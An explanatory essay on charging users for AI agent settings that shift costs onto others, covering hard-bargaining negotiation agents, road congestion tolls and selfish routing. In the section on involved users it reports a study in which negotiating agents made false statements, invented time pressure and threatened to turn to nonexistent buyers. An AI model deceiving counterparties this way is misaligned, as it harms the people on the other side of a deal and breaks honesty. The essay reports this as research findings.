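# Charging users for AI agent settings that shift costs onto others

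## Self-favouring agents and the idea of charging for them

An AI agent is software that carries out a task for someone, such as searching, making offers, paying or driving, with little supervision. Economists call the person or firm it acts for the principal, who is usually the user. Users can often tell an agent how to go about its task, and a self-favouring setting is an option or instruction that makes the agent give their interests more weight than other people's. Part of what the user gains may come at the expense of other people's money, time or safety, and the user has no financial reason to care. The standard economic remedy for such costs is to put a price on them. The question is whether this can work for the settings of AI agents.

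### Who gains and who pays

A person selling a used car might tell their AI agent to "negotiate hard". If the instruction works, the seller gets perhaps $300 more, which is a transfer because the buyer pays exactly that much more. But hard bargaining also prevents some deals that would have suited both sides and delays others. Nobody gains from the failed deals and delays, and the buyer bears part of the loss despite having no say in the seller's instruction.

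A passenger who picks a driverless car's most assertive driving profile arrives a little sooner. But the car takes gaps that it would leave under a less assertive profile, so cars behind it brake, drivers trying to merge wait longer, and cyclists may face slightly more risk.

A shopping agent may send several hundred requests to online shops where a person would open a handful of pages. Its user gets a lower price or a scarce item. The shops pay for the traffic, and other customers wait when the servers are busy.

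A third party is anyone affected by the setting who did not choose it. Third parties include the counterparty, the person or agent on the other side of a deal, like the buyer of the used car. A third party with no part in any deal, like the cyclist, is a bystander. The difference matters because a counterparty can at least refuse the deal.

### What a charge does

An externality, or external cost, is a cost that someone's action imposes on others and that the person acting does not pay. The marginal external cost is the extra cost to others of one more unit of the action, such as one more trip or one more request. A corrective charge, also called a Pigouvian tax, is set equal to the marginal external cost. It makes the user internalise that cost, meaning take it into account when deciding.

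Suppose the shopping agent works in batches of 100 requests. The first batch saves its user $1.00 on average, the second a further 40 cents, the third 15 cents and the fourth 5 cents. Each batch costs the shops and their other customers 20 cents. If requests are free, the user has the agent send all four batches, which saves the user $1.60 and costs other people 80 cents, for a net gain of 80 cents. If the user is charged 20 cents a batch, the user stops at two, because the third and fourth would each save less than the charge. The user then saves $1.40 and other people bear 40 cents in costs, so the net gain rises to $1.00. The user also pays 40 cents in charges, but this doesn't change the net gain because it is a transfer to whoever collects it.

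Two batches still go out and still do some harm to other people. This is intended, because the second batch is worth twice the harm it does. A charge of 50 cents would also stop the second batch, losing a net gain of 20 cents.

Tradable permits achieve the same result as a charge, but the authority sets the quantity instead of the price. Each permit gives its holder the right to a fixed amount of a limited activity, and the holder may sell it. The authority decides how many batches there should be in total and issues that many permits. Users who would gain most from an extra batch buy permits from those who would gain least, and this trading determines the price.

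### Taxing the harm, or bargaining over it

The case for a charge is about a century old. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Arthur Pigou compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to everybody. The two differ when one person, in selling a service to another, harms people who cannot make either of them pay. His examples include game preserves whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land, and motor cars that wear out the roads. Seller and customer cannot fix this by changing their contract, because the people harmed are not part of it, but the state can fix it by taxing the activity. Pigou thought Britain's petrol duty and car licence tax, which paid for the roads, applied this principle, though very incompletely.

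This argument applies easily to the assertive car, with the company that supplies the agent as the seller and the user as the customer. It applies less well to hard bargaining, because the person who loses is a party to the contract being negotiated and much of the loss is a transfer to the user.

Pigou also warned against applying the argument too widely. When a better process lowers prices, the owners of the old plant lose money. He thought it a fallacy to count that loss as a social cost, as some writers wanted to, because buyers gain what the old producers lose. The same reasoning applies to a shopping agent that finds a cheaper shop. The more expensive shop loses a sale, but charging for that loss would only discourage useful searching.

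Forty years later, Ronald Coase challenged this whole approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), arguing that harm is reciprocal. If a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, silencing it helps the doctor but hurts the confectioner, so what matters is which harm is more serious. He then argued that the parties could often settle this themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer is worth keeping only if it brings in more than $3. If the law does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have it removed, and the rancher gives up that money by keeping it. The third steer costs the rancher $3 either way, so the herd is the same size, and the law affects only which of them ends up richer.

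Anyone designing a charge should consider that the victim can sometimes avoid the harm more cheaply than the person causing it. Coase pointed out that if the rancher paid for all damage, and the farmer could never agree to leave a badly trampled strip unplanted, there would be too few cattle and too much planting. A website may be in the farmer's position. If it could serve agents from a plain data feed at a tenth of the cost, a fee based on the cost of serving them full pages would be too high.

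The cattle example assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Coase accepted that government regulation might work better when smoke affects a vast number of people. But he believed that economists overrated regulation and that doing nothing would often cost less.

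### Could agents do the bargaining?

Software can cheaply find the other party, bargain and check compliance, so AI agents make Coase's alternative worth considering again. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, describes AI as already "collapsing" the costs of these tasks. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) sets out a scheme called *agentic copyright*, in which personal agents would negotiate licences with AI companies for writers and artists who are each too small to do it alone. The boldest version is in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay that Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity. In one of its examples, a delivery truck's agent is quoted a price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents a "clean air fee" or takes another route. In another, the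 agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a joint price for a factory's extra emissions.

If such bargaining worked everywhere, nobody would need a corrective charge. It probably will work in some places, especially where a few parties know each other and deal repeatedly, like a large website and a company whose agents visit it every day. It is much harder with the assertive car, because a driver who brakes for it does not know which profile the passenger chose, and the encounter is over in two seconds. Similarly, a shopper who waits for a slow page cannot trace the delay to anybody's agent. However easy bargaining becomes, people cannot send an agent to bargain over a loss if they do not know that it is happening or who is causing it.

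Somebody must also decide who holds which rights before the bargaining starts, such as whether a car may take the gap unless others pay it to hold back, or must pay to take it. Krier accepts that this choice is collective and political, and that it affects more than who gets rich. For example, a poor farmer who needs cash may sell a right cheaply even if it is worth more to the farmer than to the buyer. Krier also accepts that courts must enforce the agreements.

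Secrecy is another obstacle, and lower bargaining costs do not remove it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce the spending that all firms depend on. Even when negotiation is free, private agreements among the firms break down, because each firm does better by automating regardless of what the others do, and none can observe or verify how much another has automated. The agent settings in a user's account are about as hard for outsiders to check.

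Relying on agents to bargain away the harm is also somewhat circular, because hard bargaining is one of the harms. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a two-stage game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over the gains from a deal. Economists have long known that people can benefit from sending a negotiator who is less desperate to settle than they are. There are fewer practical limits on doing this with software than with human negotiators. Hadfield and Koh raise the danger of a "race to the bottom" in which tough bargaining destroys the gains the agents were meant to divide, but they offer it as a possibility for economists to study and have not shown that it happens.

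### Aligned with the user, or with everyone

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment by whose goals the system pursues. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others. It has social alignment if it pursues society's goals, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two consists of externalities, the system's effects on people other than its operator. In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. The system does what he built it to do but also drives political polarisation, and he carries on after learning this.

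An agent that bargains ruthlessly when its user tells it to is likewise a success of direct alignment. Better techniques for making agents follow their users will therefore not remove the costs of self-favouring settings, and may well raise them. A perfectly altruistic user would choose the considerate setting unprompted, as Korinek and Balwit note of operators in general, but a policy cannot count on users being altruistic.

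A socially aligned AI system can still harm others. A company whose AI takes customers from a rival imposes a large cost on that rival, but Korinek and Balwit count the system as socially aligned, because society has decided to allow competition that benefits consumers and stays within the law. In their account, an AI system must obey only those preferences on which society broadly agrees. That test is hard for a charge on settings to meet. Most people would probably agree that a car should not endanger a cyclist to save its passenger ten seconds, but many would say that how tough a seller may be is the seller's own business.

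Where there is agreement, Korinek and Balwit call taxes and subsidies "a classic fix". They prefer these to bans when an activity is excessive but some of it is worth having, and they add that the revenue can go to the people harmed. They have in mind the tracking of individuals and excessive automation.

### Sensible for each, worse for all

The problem can arise even when nobody is especially selfish. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume on the economics of transformative AI, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that it can be rational for every consumer and firm to adopt agents even though the overall result is worse than it could have been. Their main example is job applications. Suppose that 100 people compete for 10 jobs and each sends 5 applications. An applicant whose agent sends 50 improves her chances. If everyone does the same, employers have 5,000 applications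 to read instead of 500, and still only 10 people get jobs. Shahidi and colleagues point out that employers also find it harder to spot the right candidate, which makes the matches worse.

Something similar may happen in bargaining. People settle partly because they run out of time and patience. An agent's limit is computing power, so it can start negotiating a summer rental in January, hold many negotiations at once and keep them all going. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for some of these actions, for example with a fee for each social media post. They see a "Pigouvian logic" in the fees that some websites have begun to charge automated visitors. They leave open the empirical question of whether agents do more good than harm overall.

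### Proposals so far

As of late 2026, no government or platform appears to charge users by how strongly an agent's setting favours them. The AI taxes under discussion have other targets. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia has approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and describes a bill in Congress for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) considers taxes on electricity, carbon emissions or amounts of computation to make AI less wasteful. *Token Taxes* proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. A formal model in *Delegation Rights* (2026) is closer to the problem because it includes the costs that agents using people's accounts impose on platforms and third parties. In that model, these costs fall as investment on the agent's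 side rises, but the user's choice of setting is not a factor.

The most similar proposal is in *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). Agents would trade in a controlled market where each has a fixed identity tied to a verified legal owner, and where harmful actions carry a direct cost. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes searching slower and less accurate for all the others. The database would therefore charge a fee on submission, high for text that is 95% redundant and low for something new and verifiable. The paper also suggests tiny taxes on each interaction between agents, modelled on proposals to slow high-speed financial trading, to deter "brute-force negotiation tactics" and rapid automated queries.

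Tomašev and colleagues concede that such micro-taxes have risks and downsides. One downside for self-favouring settings is that the tax is charged per message, and selfishness is only loosely related to the number of messages. A seller's agent that makes one harsh offer and refuses to move would pay less than one that sends twenty messages looking for terms that suit both sides.

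## Aggressive negotiation: what it costs others and what a charge would have to be

A corrective charge on hard bargaining would have to equal the loss it causes the counterparty. This loss is hard to calculate because part of it becomes the user's gain and the rest benefits nobody.

### Transfers, failed deals and wasted effort

Telling an agent to bargain hard may get the user a better price, which is a transfer from the counterparty. It may also make the deal fail, so that both sides lose whatever they would have gained from it. And it may lead both sides to put more time, money and computing power into the negotiation as each tries to get the better of the other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI agents bargaining in supply chains, makes a similar distinction between value that an agent creates, value that it hands to the other side and value that it destroys through delay.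 Firms can now use agents to haggle with suppliers that were never worth a human negotiator's time, so all three effects may become more common.

A pure transfer gives no efficiency reason for a charge, where efficiency means the total of everyone's gains, whoever gets them. Suppose the used-car sale was certain to go through anyway. A charge equal to the seller's extra $300 might persuade the seller to stop bargaining hard, but it would not raise the total, and somebody would have to pay to collect it. People may still object to the transfer, perhaps because the buyer is poor or the seller lied, but a charge based on those objections would need a different argument, about fairness or honesty.

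### Why the charge must cover the transfer too

Hard bargaining is wasteful when it makes deals fail. Suppose a buyer values an item at $40 more than the seller does. If both sides use mild agents, 95% of such deals close and the two sides split the $40 equally, so each can expect $19 (95% of $20). If one user switches to a hard setting, that user's agent takes $30 of the $40, but only 90% of the deals close. The user can then expect $27 and the counterparty $9.

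The user has gained $8 and the counterparty has lost $10. The $2 difference is their combined loss, which comes entirely from the extra failed deals. If the user is charged $2, the aggressive agent still leaves them with $25, compared with $19 from a mild agent. No charge below $8 will change the user's choice. A charge of $10, the counterparty's full loss, leaves the user with $17, so the mild agent becomes the better choice.

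So the charge has to cover the $8 transfer, even though the transfer alone wouldn't justify one. The $8 makes risking the deal worthwhile for the user. In general, if a setting gains the user T and destroys D, the counterparty loses T + D. A charge of D alone deters only users who gain less than D.

A charge of $8.50 would also stop this user, but the charge is set at $10 because users gain different amounts. Someone whose hard agent also saves them $3 worth of time gains $11 and costs the counterparty $10. The total rises by $1, so this person should use the hard agent, and with a $10 charge they still would. Someone who gains $9 lowers the total by $1, but would still use it if the charge were $8.50.

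The charge is hard to set because the authority must know the counterparty's loss. The loss depends on the price mild agents would have agreed and on what the item is worth to the counterparty, which people conceal while they bargain. If the counterparty received the charge as compensation, they would also have a reason to exaggerate their loss.

An authority could instead charge for failed deals, which are easier to count, but the charge would have to be large. The hard setting causes only five extra failures in every hundred deals, so cancelling an $8 gain would take a charge of $160 per failure, four times what the deal was worth. Users with mild agents would also have to pay it, because 5% of their deals fail anyway. They would pay an average of $8 per deal out of an expected gain of $19.

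### When both sides choose hard agents

The counterparty can choose a hard agent too. Hadfield and Koh call this two-stage game a "preference selection game". They give no numbers for it, but the $40 deal can serve as an example. Suppose that two hard agents close only 60% of deals and split the $40 equally when they do. Each side can then expect $12 on average.

| | Counterparty chooses mild | Counterparty chooses hard |
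|---|---|---|
| **User chooses mild** | User $19, counterparty $19 | User $9, counterparty $27 |
| **User chooses hard** | User $27, counterparty $9 | User $12, counterparty $12 |

The user does better with a hard agent whatever the counterparty does, getting $27 instead of $19 against a mild agent and $12 instead of $9 against a hard one. The same is true for the counterparty, so both choose hard agents and get $12 each, when they could have had $19 each if both had chosen mild ones. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

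A charge on each hard agent can stop both users from choosing one. At $10, a mild agent is the better choice against either type of opponent. At $5, a hard agent is still better against a mild one ($22 after the charge, compared with $19 for a mild agent), but a mild agent is better against a hard one ($9, compared with $7 for a hard agent after the charge). One user then ends up with a hard agent and the other with a mild one, and their combined gains before the charge rise from $24 to $36, out of a possible $38. So even a charge too low to make both users choose mild agents could recover most of the loss, although the user who commits to a hard agent first would get most of the benefit.

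The correct charge is also harder to calculate in this game because the charge on one user's setting should depend on what the other side has chosen. Switching to a hard agent costs a mild counterparty $10, but it costs a hard one $15, because the hard counterparty's expected gain falls from $27 to $12.

The result also depends heavily on two hard agents closing 60% of their deals. If they closed fewer than 45%, each side could expect less than $9, and anyone facing a hard agent would do better by giving way. Both sides get stuck with hard agents only if those agents lose enough deals to leave both sides worse off, but not so many that either side would earn more by giving way.

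Agents may also be able to avoid mutual hard bargaining in a way that people can't. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code, and that Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this can make cooperation stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. For example, each side could use a program that is mild if the other side's program is identical and hard otherwise. Anyone who then switched to an agent that is always hard would meet a hard agent in return and get $12 instead of $19. This requires no charge, but each side must be able to inspect the other's instructions, which most negotiators would rather keep secret, and be sure that those instructions are the ones in use.

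### Some deals fail anyway

Even a perfectly enforced charge would not save every worthwhile deal. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can do so under fairly ordinary conditions. These are that buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, neither can be sure whether the buyer values the item more, either may walk away, and no outsider puts in money. Buyers then gain by understating the item's value to them and sellers by overstating it, which causes some deals to fail.

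The loss can be large. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Even the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25, so about 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. These are the deals with the smallest gains, and losing them costs the traders about 16% of the total possible gains.

One scheme would save all of these deals, and it works rather like a corrective charge. A sale takes place whenever the buyer's stated value exceeds the seller's stated cost. The buyer pays the seller's stated cost, and the seller receives the buyer's stated value. Each side then collects the whole gain from the deal, so neither can profit from exaggerating. But if the cost is $40 and the value is $70, the buyer pays $40, the seller receives $70, and an outsider must supply the other $30, which is the entire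 gain from the deal. Correcting the incentives completely would therefore take a large subsidy, whereas a charge on hard settings is supposed to raise money.

The result also makes a failed deal poor evidence against anyone, because an authority cannot easily tell whether an aggressive setting caused the failure. The buyer may have valued the item at less than it cost the seller, or both sides may have used mild settings and each held out for a slightly better price than the other would accept.

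### Spending money to win the argument

Two sides can also waste money on a deal that is certain to go through. An agent can simulate its opponent, search for weaknesses or think for longer before each offer, and the other side can do the same. Economists model this as a contest in which two equal rivals compete for a prize, say $100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival who spends x dollars while the other spends y has an expected net gain of 100 × x/(x + y) − x dollars.

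In equilibrium each rival spends $25, so together they spend half the value of the prize trying to win it. One more dollar would raise a rival's chance of winning from 50% to just under 51%, which is worth about a dollar, so neither has a reason to spend more or less. Each has an even chance of the prize and can expect $50 − $25 = $25. If they had spent nothing and tossed a coin, each could have expected $50.

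With a 100% charge, every dollar of spending costs two. Each rival cuts spending to $12.50, and the total waste falls from $50 to $25. The rivals are no worse off, because each still pays $25 in all, half in spending and half in charges. The authority collects $25 that the rivals would otherwise have wasted. No other charge in these examples works as well, and an agent's computing bill is much easier to measure than its toughness.

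No charge removes the waste entirely. At a rate of 300%, each rival would still spend $6.25. The prize is a pure transfer, so the ideal amount of spending is zero. The harm from an extra dollar also grows as total spending shrinks: it costs the other rival about $1 when each is spending $25, and about $2 when each is spending $12.50.

In a real negotiation, however, some of the effort is useful, because an agent that thinks for longer may find terms that suit both sides better. A charge on computing, such as the surcharge on model use proposed in *Token Taxes*, would discourage this useful effort too.

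### Does asking for aggression work?

These calculations assume that a hard setting gets the user a better price. The closest thing to a market test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which ran for a week among 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend. Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what bargaining style. The researchers turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent, and the agents then traded with each other without checking back with anyone.

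Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then handed over the goods.

Some participants told their agents to be friendly, while others told theirs to lowball. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average, and the advantage shrank to about $1 once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more, which could easily be chance. The estimated difference in an item's chance of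 selling was 5 percentage points, and a difference at least that large would arise about 43% of the time even if the instructions had no effect.

This is weak evidence that aggression never works. The participants chose their own instructions, so aggressive and friendly bargainers may have differed in other ways, and they were trading with colleagues in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive. The $40 example depends on a drop of 5 percentage points in closed deals, and the sample was small enough that an effect of that size could have gone undetected in this market. Still, these results give an authority no basis for a charge.

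The choice of model made a clearer difference. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

People did not seem to notice these losses. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could be chance. An authority that needs to know the counterparty's loss therefore cannot rely on the counterparty to report it.

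### Cold agents lose deals, dominant ones move the price

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that produced much more data on how instructions affect bargaining. The researchers invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, and 278 took part. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a chair, a job contract and a rental contract, with every agent facing every other. There were 180,098 negotiations in all.

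The researchers had an AI model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and on dominance, meaning being firm and pressing one's own interests. An agent could score high on both.

Warm agents did better overall because they closed more deals, though they tended to get slightly worse terms when a deal closed. Dominance mattered mainly for the price of the chair, where an agent that scored 50 points higher on dominance could expect about $3 more, compared with an average gain of about $28. It had no significant effect on what agents earned overall in the other three exercises.

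Vaccaro and colleagues also say that dominant agents tend to cause impasses, and Walsh repeats this in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article from MIT's business school. But in their own regressions, dominance had no statistically significant effect on whether the agents reached a deal in any of the four exercises. Dominant agents did take longer to negotiate, with 50 extra points of dominance associated with about two more messages, compared with an average of 11. When the job and rental negotiations ended in a deal, dominance also lowered the combined value, but 50 extra points reduced it by less than half a percent.

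"Hard bargaining" can mean coldness or dominance, and a charge would need to treat them differently. Coldness breaks deals, but it also lowers the user's own earnings, so users already have a reason to avoid it. Dominance sometimes raises the user's earnings, but in this competition the gain came almost entirely from the other party. The $40 example assumes a single setting that both raises the user's earnings and breaks deals, and the competition gave little evidence of one.

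Users may choose badly. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, instructions became less warm and more dominant on average after they saw how their agents compared with others, although being less warm made their results worse. Telling users what works might save more deals than a charge would.

An agent's tone also doesn't reveal how far it favours its user. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions demanded ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents kept walking away from it, and it struggled to win much for its user. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well for its user and left the other side satisfied. A charge on settings that sound aggressive would have applied to "The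 Art of the Deal" but not to "Therapist 2.0".

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. If so, the efficiency argument for a charge is weakest when the counterparty is most exposed. A tenant with nowhere else to go, for example, will accept harsh terms, so a landlord's aggressive agent loses few deals, and nearly all of what the tenant loses goes to the landlord.

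### What changes when the user stays involved

Most people would stay involved after picking a setting. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user remains available during the negotiation. They compared pairs of negotiations with the same user goals. In one version, the agent received the goals in writing at the start. In the other, it had to consult the user, played by another AI model, and get the user's consent before closing a deal. The experiment included 11,200 runs across seven bargaining games and eight models.

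Payouts to the side with an involved user were 13.7% higher on average. The gain was 36% in a game about the price of a single item and 26% in a game about dividing $100. Payouts did not improve significantly in two games where the sides valued goods differently and could both gain by trading them. Much of the extra payout therefore probably came from the other side. The agents also made more offers, 5.0 on average instead of 2.9, and conceded less each time.

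Misconduct towards the counterparty also rose, from 2.6% of runs to 5.5%. Most of it was false statements about the state of the negotiation, such as overstating how far the other side had moved. Some agents invented time pressure or threatened to turn to buyers who did not exist. Across the runs, an agent's misconduct had almost no correlation with its payout.

Even a user who answered every question with a phrase like "I'll leave it to you" raised the misconduct rate to 3.7% of runs, but the payout did not increase. A charge on the user's setting would not apply because the user had asked for nothing aggressive, and there would be no gain for it to cancel.

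The choice of model mattered far more. With an involved user, misconduct towards the counterparty ranged from 0.4% of runs for GPT-5.6 Terra to 12.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company that builds or selects the model can act on this difference much more easily than the user can. Pan and colleagues used simulated users and an AI judge, so the exact rates may differ for real users.

### Skill matters more than the setting

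In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found that a user's instructions can matter a great deal, which seems to contradict Project Deal. Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for agents negotiating the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry, covering both the buyer's and the seller's role. Participants could test their playbooks as often as they liked, and earned a bigger bonus the more their agents won. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving $4,000 to divide.

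Results varied widely, clustering at an even split and at no deal. Differences in the text of the instructions explained 63% of the variation, while measured personal characteristics such as demographics and personality explained about 17%. *Agentic Interactions* calls the underlying skill "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to do what one wants.

Every participant wanted as much of the $4,000 as possible, so all the agents had the same self-favouring goal, yet some won far more than others. A charge based on that goal would have been the same for all of them, regardless of how much their counterparties lost. The apparent conflict with Project Deal may arise because a long playbook that its author has tested repeatedly can contain real bargaining skill, whereas the instruction "negotiate hard" adds very little to what a capable model would do anyway.

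Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas on the experiment, suggests that wording may matter less once developers train agents specifically to negotiate, because the agents would work out a strategy from the user's main aims. If so, results would depend more on the model and less on the user's skill.

Researchers disagree about how much the model matters now. Imas and colleagues report that better models made "not much of a difference". *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares four leading models with human negotiators, likewise finds that stronger models bargain no better. But Stanford HAI's *the art of the automated negotiation* summarises a study of consumer markets in which agents differed greatly in skill. Project Deal also supports the view that the model matters, and its evidence is especially useful because the researchers assigned models at random and the goods were real. However,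 it tested only two models, both now a year old.

Taken at face value, the Project Deal figures closely resemble the contest for a prize. If only the seller upgrades from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then upgrades too, the price falls by $2.45, which leaves both sides paying for a more expensive model and the price only 23 cents above where it started.

A charge on aggressive settings would not address this. A user who typed "negotiate hard" would pay it even though the instruction had no measurable effect, while a user whose stronger model politely got a better price would not. If the differences come from the model or from the user's skill, the setting is the wrong thing to charge for, even if it could be observed.

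Charging for stronger models instead would discourage some uses that benefit both sides. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Some of those deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users, but others probably would not have happened at all, and they left both sides better off. In the competition, the instructions that earned the most points in the job and rental negotiations told the agent to reason at length before making an offer. That agent ranked in the 99th percentile for the combined value of its deals, and its counterparts were among the most satisfied. A charge on computing power would have discouraged this reasoning.

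This evidence is provisional, because none of these experiments randomly assigned a hard or mild setting to otherwise identical users of current models and then measured both the counterparty's loss and the number of failed deals. An authority would need that experiment before it could set the amount of the charge, and would have to repeat it for each kind of market, since the results on dominance differed even between the chair and the table.

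## Selfish routing: how the charge is calculated

Delay on a road is easier to price than hard bargaining. An authority can estimate delay from traffic counts, without asking anyone what a deal was worth to them, and nobody gains from most of the time that drivers lose in a jam. Economists and computer scientists have worked out the exact correct charge for simple road networks.

### Two roads

The standard example goes back to Pigou. Each morning 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers on it, so it takes 6 minutes if 100 drivers use it and an hour if all 1,000 do.

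The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so drivers who care only about their own time all take it, and every trip lasts an hour. If half of them took the wide road, their trips would still last an hour, but the other half would arrive in 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45 minutes. No split does better, because if x is the share of drivers on the narrow road, the average time is x² + (1 − x) hours, which is lowest when x is 1/2.

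The toll should equal the value of the time that one more driver adds to everyone else's trips. Each extra car on the narrow road adds a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds, to every trip there. With 500 drivers on the road, that comes to 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. If everyone values an hour at $20, the toll should be $10. A driver on the narrow road then spends 30 minutes travelling and pays a toll worth another 30 minutes, which equals the hour on the wide road, so nobody gains by switching.

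The authority has to calculate the toll from the traffic it wants rather than the current traffic. When all 1,000 drivers are on the narrow road, one more would add a full hour to the others' combined travel time. A toll equal to the value of that hour would empty the road, and every trip would again take an hour.

The right toll alone leaves the drivers no better off. Those on the wide road still spend an hour, and those on the narrow road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth the other half hour. The whole saving, worth $5,000 a day, goes to whoever collects the toll. If the authority shares it equally among the drivers, each is $5 better off, the equivalent of 15 minutes.

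### The general formula

The toll on any road is the amount of traffic, x, multiplied by the extra travel time that each extra unit of traffic adds. If travel time is t(x), the toll is x × t′(x). On the narrow road, t′(x) is 1 and the best x is 1/2, so the toll is half an hour.

Delay on real roads rises faster than this. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) gives a formula that traffic engineers commonly use, in which delay rises with the fourth power of traffic and a road at its rated capacity takes 15% longer than an empty one. A road that takes 20 minutes when empty therefore takes 23 minutes at capacity. Each driver loses 3 minutes to congestion and adds 12 minutes in total to the other drivers' trips. The toll formula gives four times the driver's own delay because delay rises with the fourth power of traffic.

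Researchers measure the damage from selfish routing by the price of anarchy, which is the total travel time when everyone routes selfishly divided by the lowest possible total. In the two-road example it is 60/45, or 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. Perfect tolls on such a network can therefore save at most a quarter of all travel time, and an authority can compare that saving with the cost of collecting the tolls. The price of anarchy can be higher when travel times curve upwards. It would be about 2.15 if the narrow road took x⁴ hours, and steeper curves can raise it without limit.

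These results assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, study networks with a limited number of agents, each large enough to affect traffic. In these networks, even the best tolls that depend only on conditions on each road may not remove all of the loss. But in the worst cases, every agent is indifferent between its current route and the one it would take under the best arrangement, so a small extra incentive might be enough to change its route.

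### Adding the agent's setting

Now suppose agents choose the routes, and each has a setting w, between 0 and 1, for the weight it gives to the delay it causes others. The agent compares roads by adding w times that delay to its user's travel time. At w = 0 it is fully selfish, and at w = 1 it counts others' time as much as its user's.

On the narrow road, the user's own time and the delay to others are both x, so the agent counts (1 + w)x. Traffic settles where this equals the one hour on the wide road, which puts 1/(1 + w) of the drivers on the narrow road. With a toll c, traffic settles where (1 + w)x + c = 1, so bringing x down to 1/2 requires a toll of (1 − w)/2.

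| Weight w | Drivers on the narrow road | Average trip (minutes) | Toll still needed (minutes of time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 800 | 50.4 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 46.7 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 571 | 45.3 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 500 | 45 | 0 |

If every agent counts other people's delay at just a quarter of its real value, the average trip is almost 10 minutes shorter. The largest possible reduction is 15 minutes.

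A fully considerate agent and a selfish agent whose user pays the full charge make the same choice. When 500 drivers are on the narrow road, the considerate agent counts 30 minutes for its user and 30 for everyone else, while the selfish agent counts 30 minutes for its user and a toll equivalent to another 30. Both totals are 60 minutes, the same as for the wide road.

Making fully considerate agents pay the full toll would overcorrect: only 250 drivers would use the narrow road, and the average trip would lengthen to 48.75 minutes. The authority could lower the toll for considerate settings, but it would have to know each agent's setting. It is simpler to charge every car on the narrow road the full toll and have the agents ignore any delay the toll already covers.

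The lower toll is also hard to defend as payment for harm, because a considerate agent that takes the narrow road delays other people as much as a selfish one does. The charge (1 − w)/2 corrects the agent's choice, but it is less than the harm whenever w is above zero.

### Half considerate, half selfish

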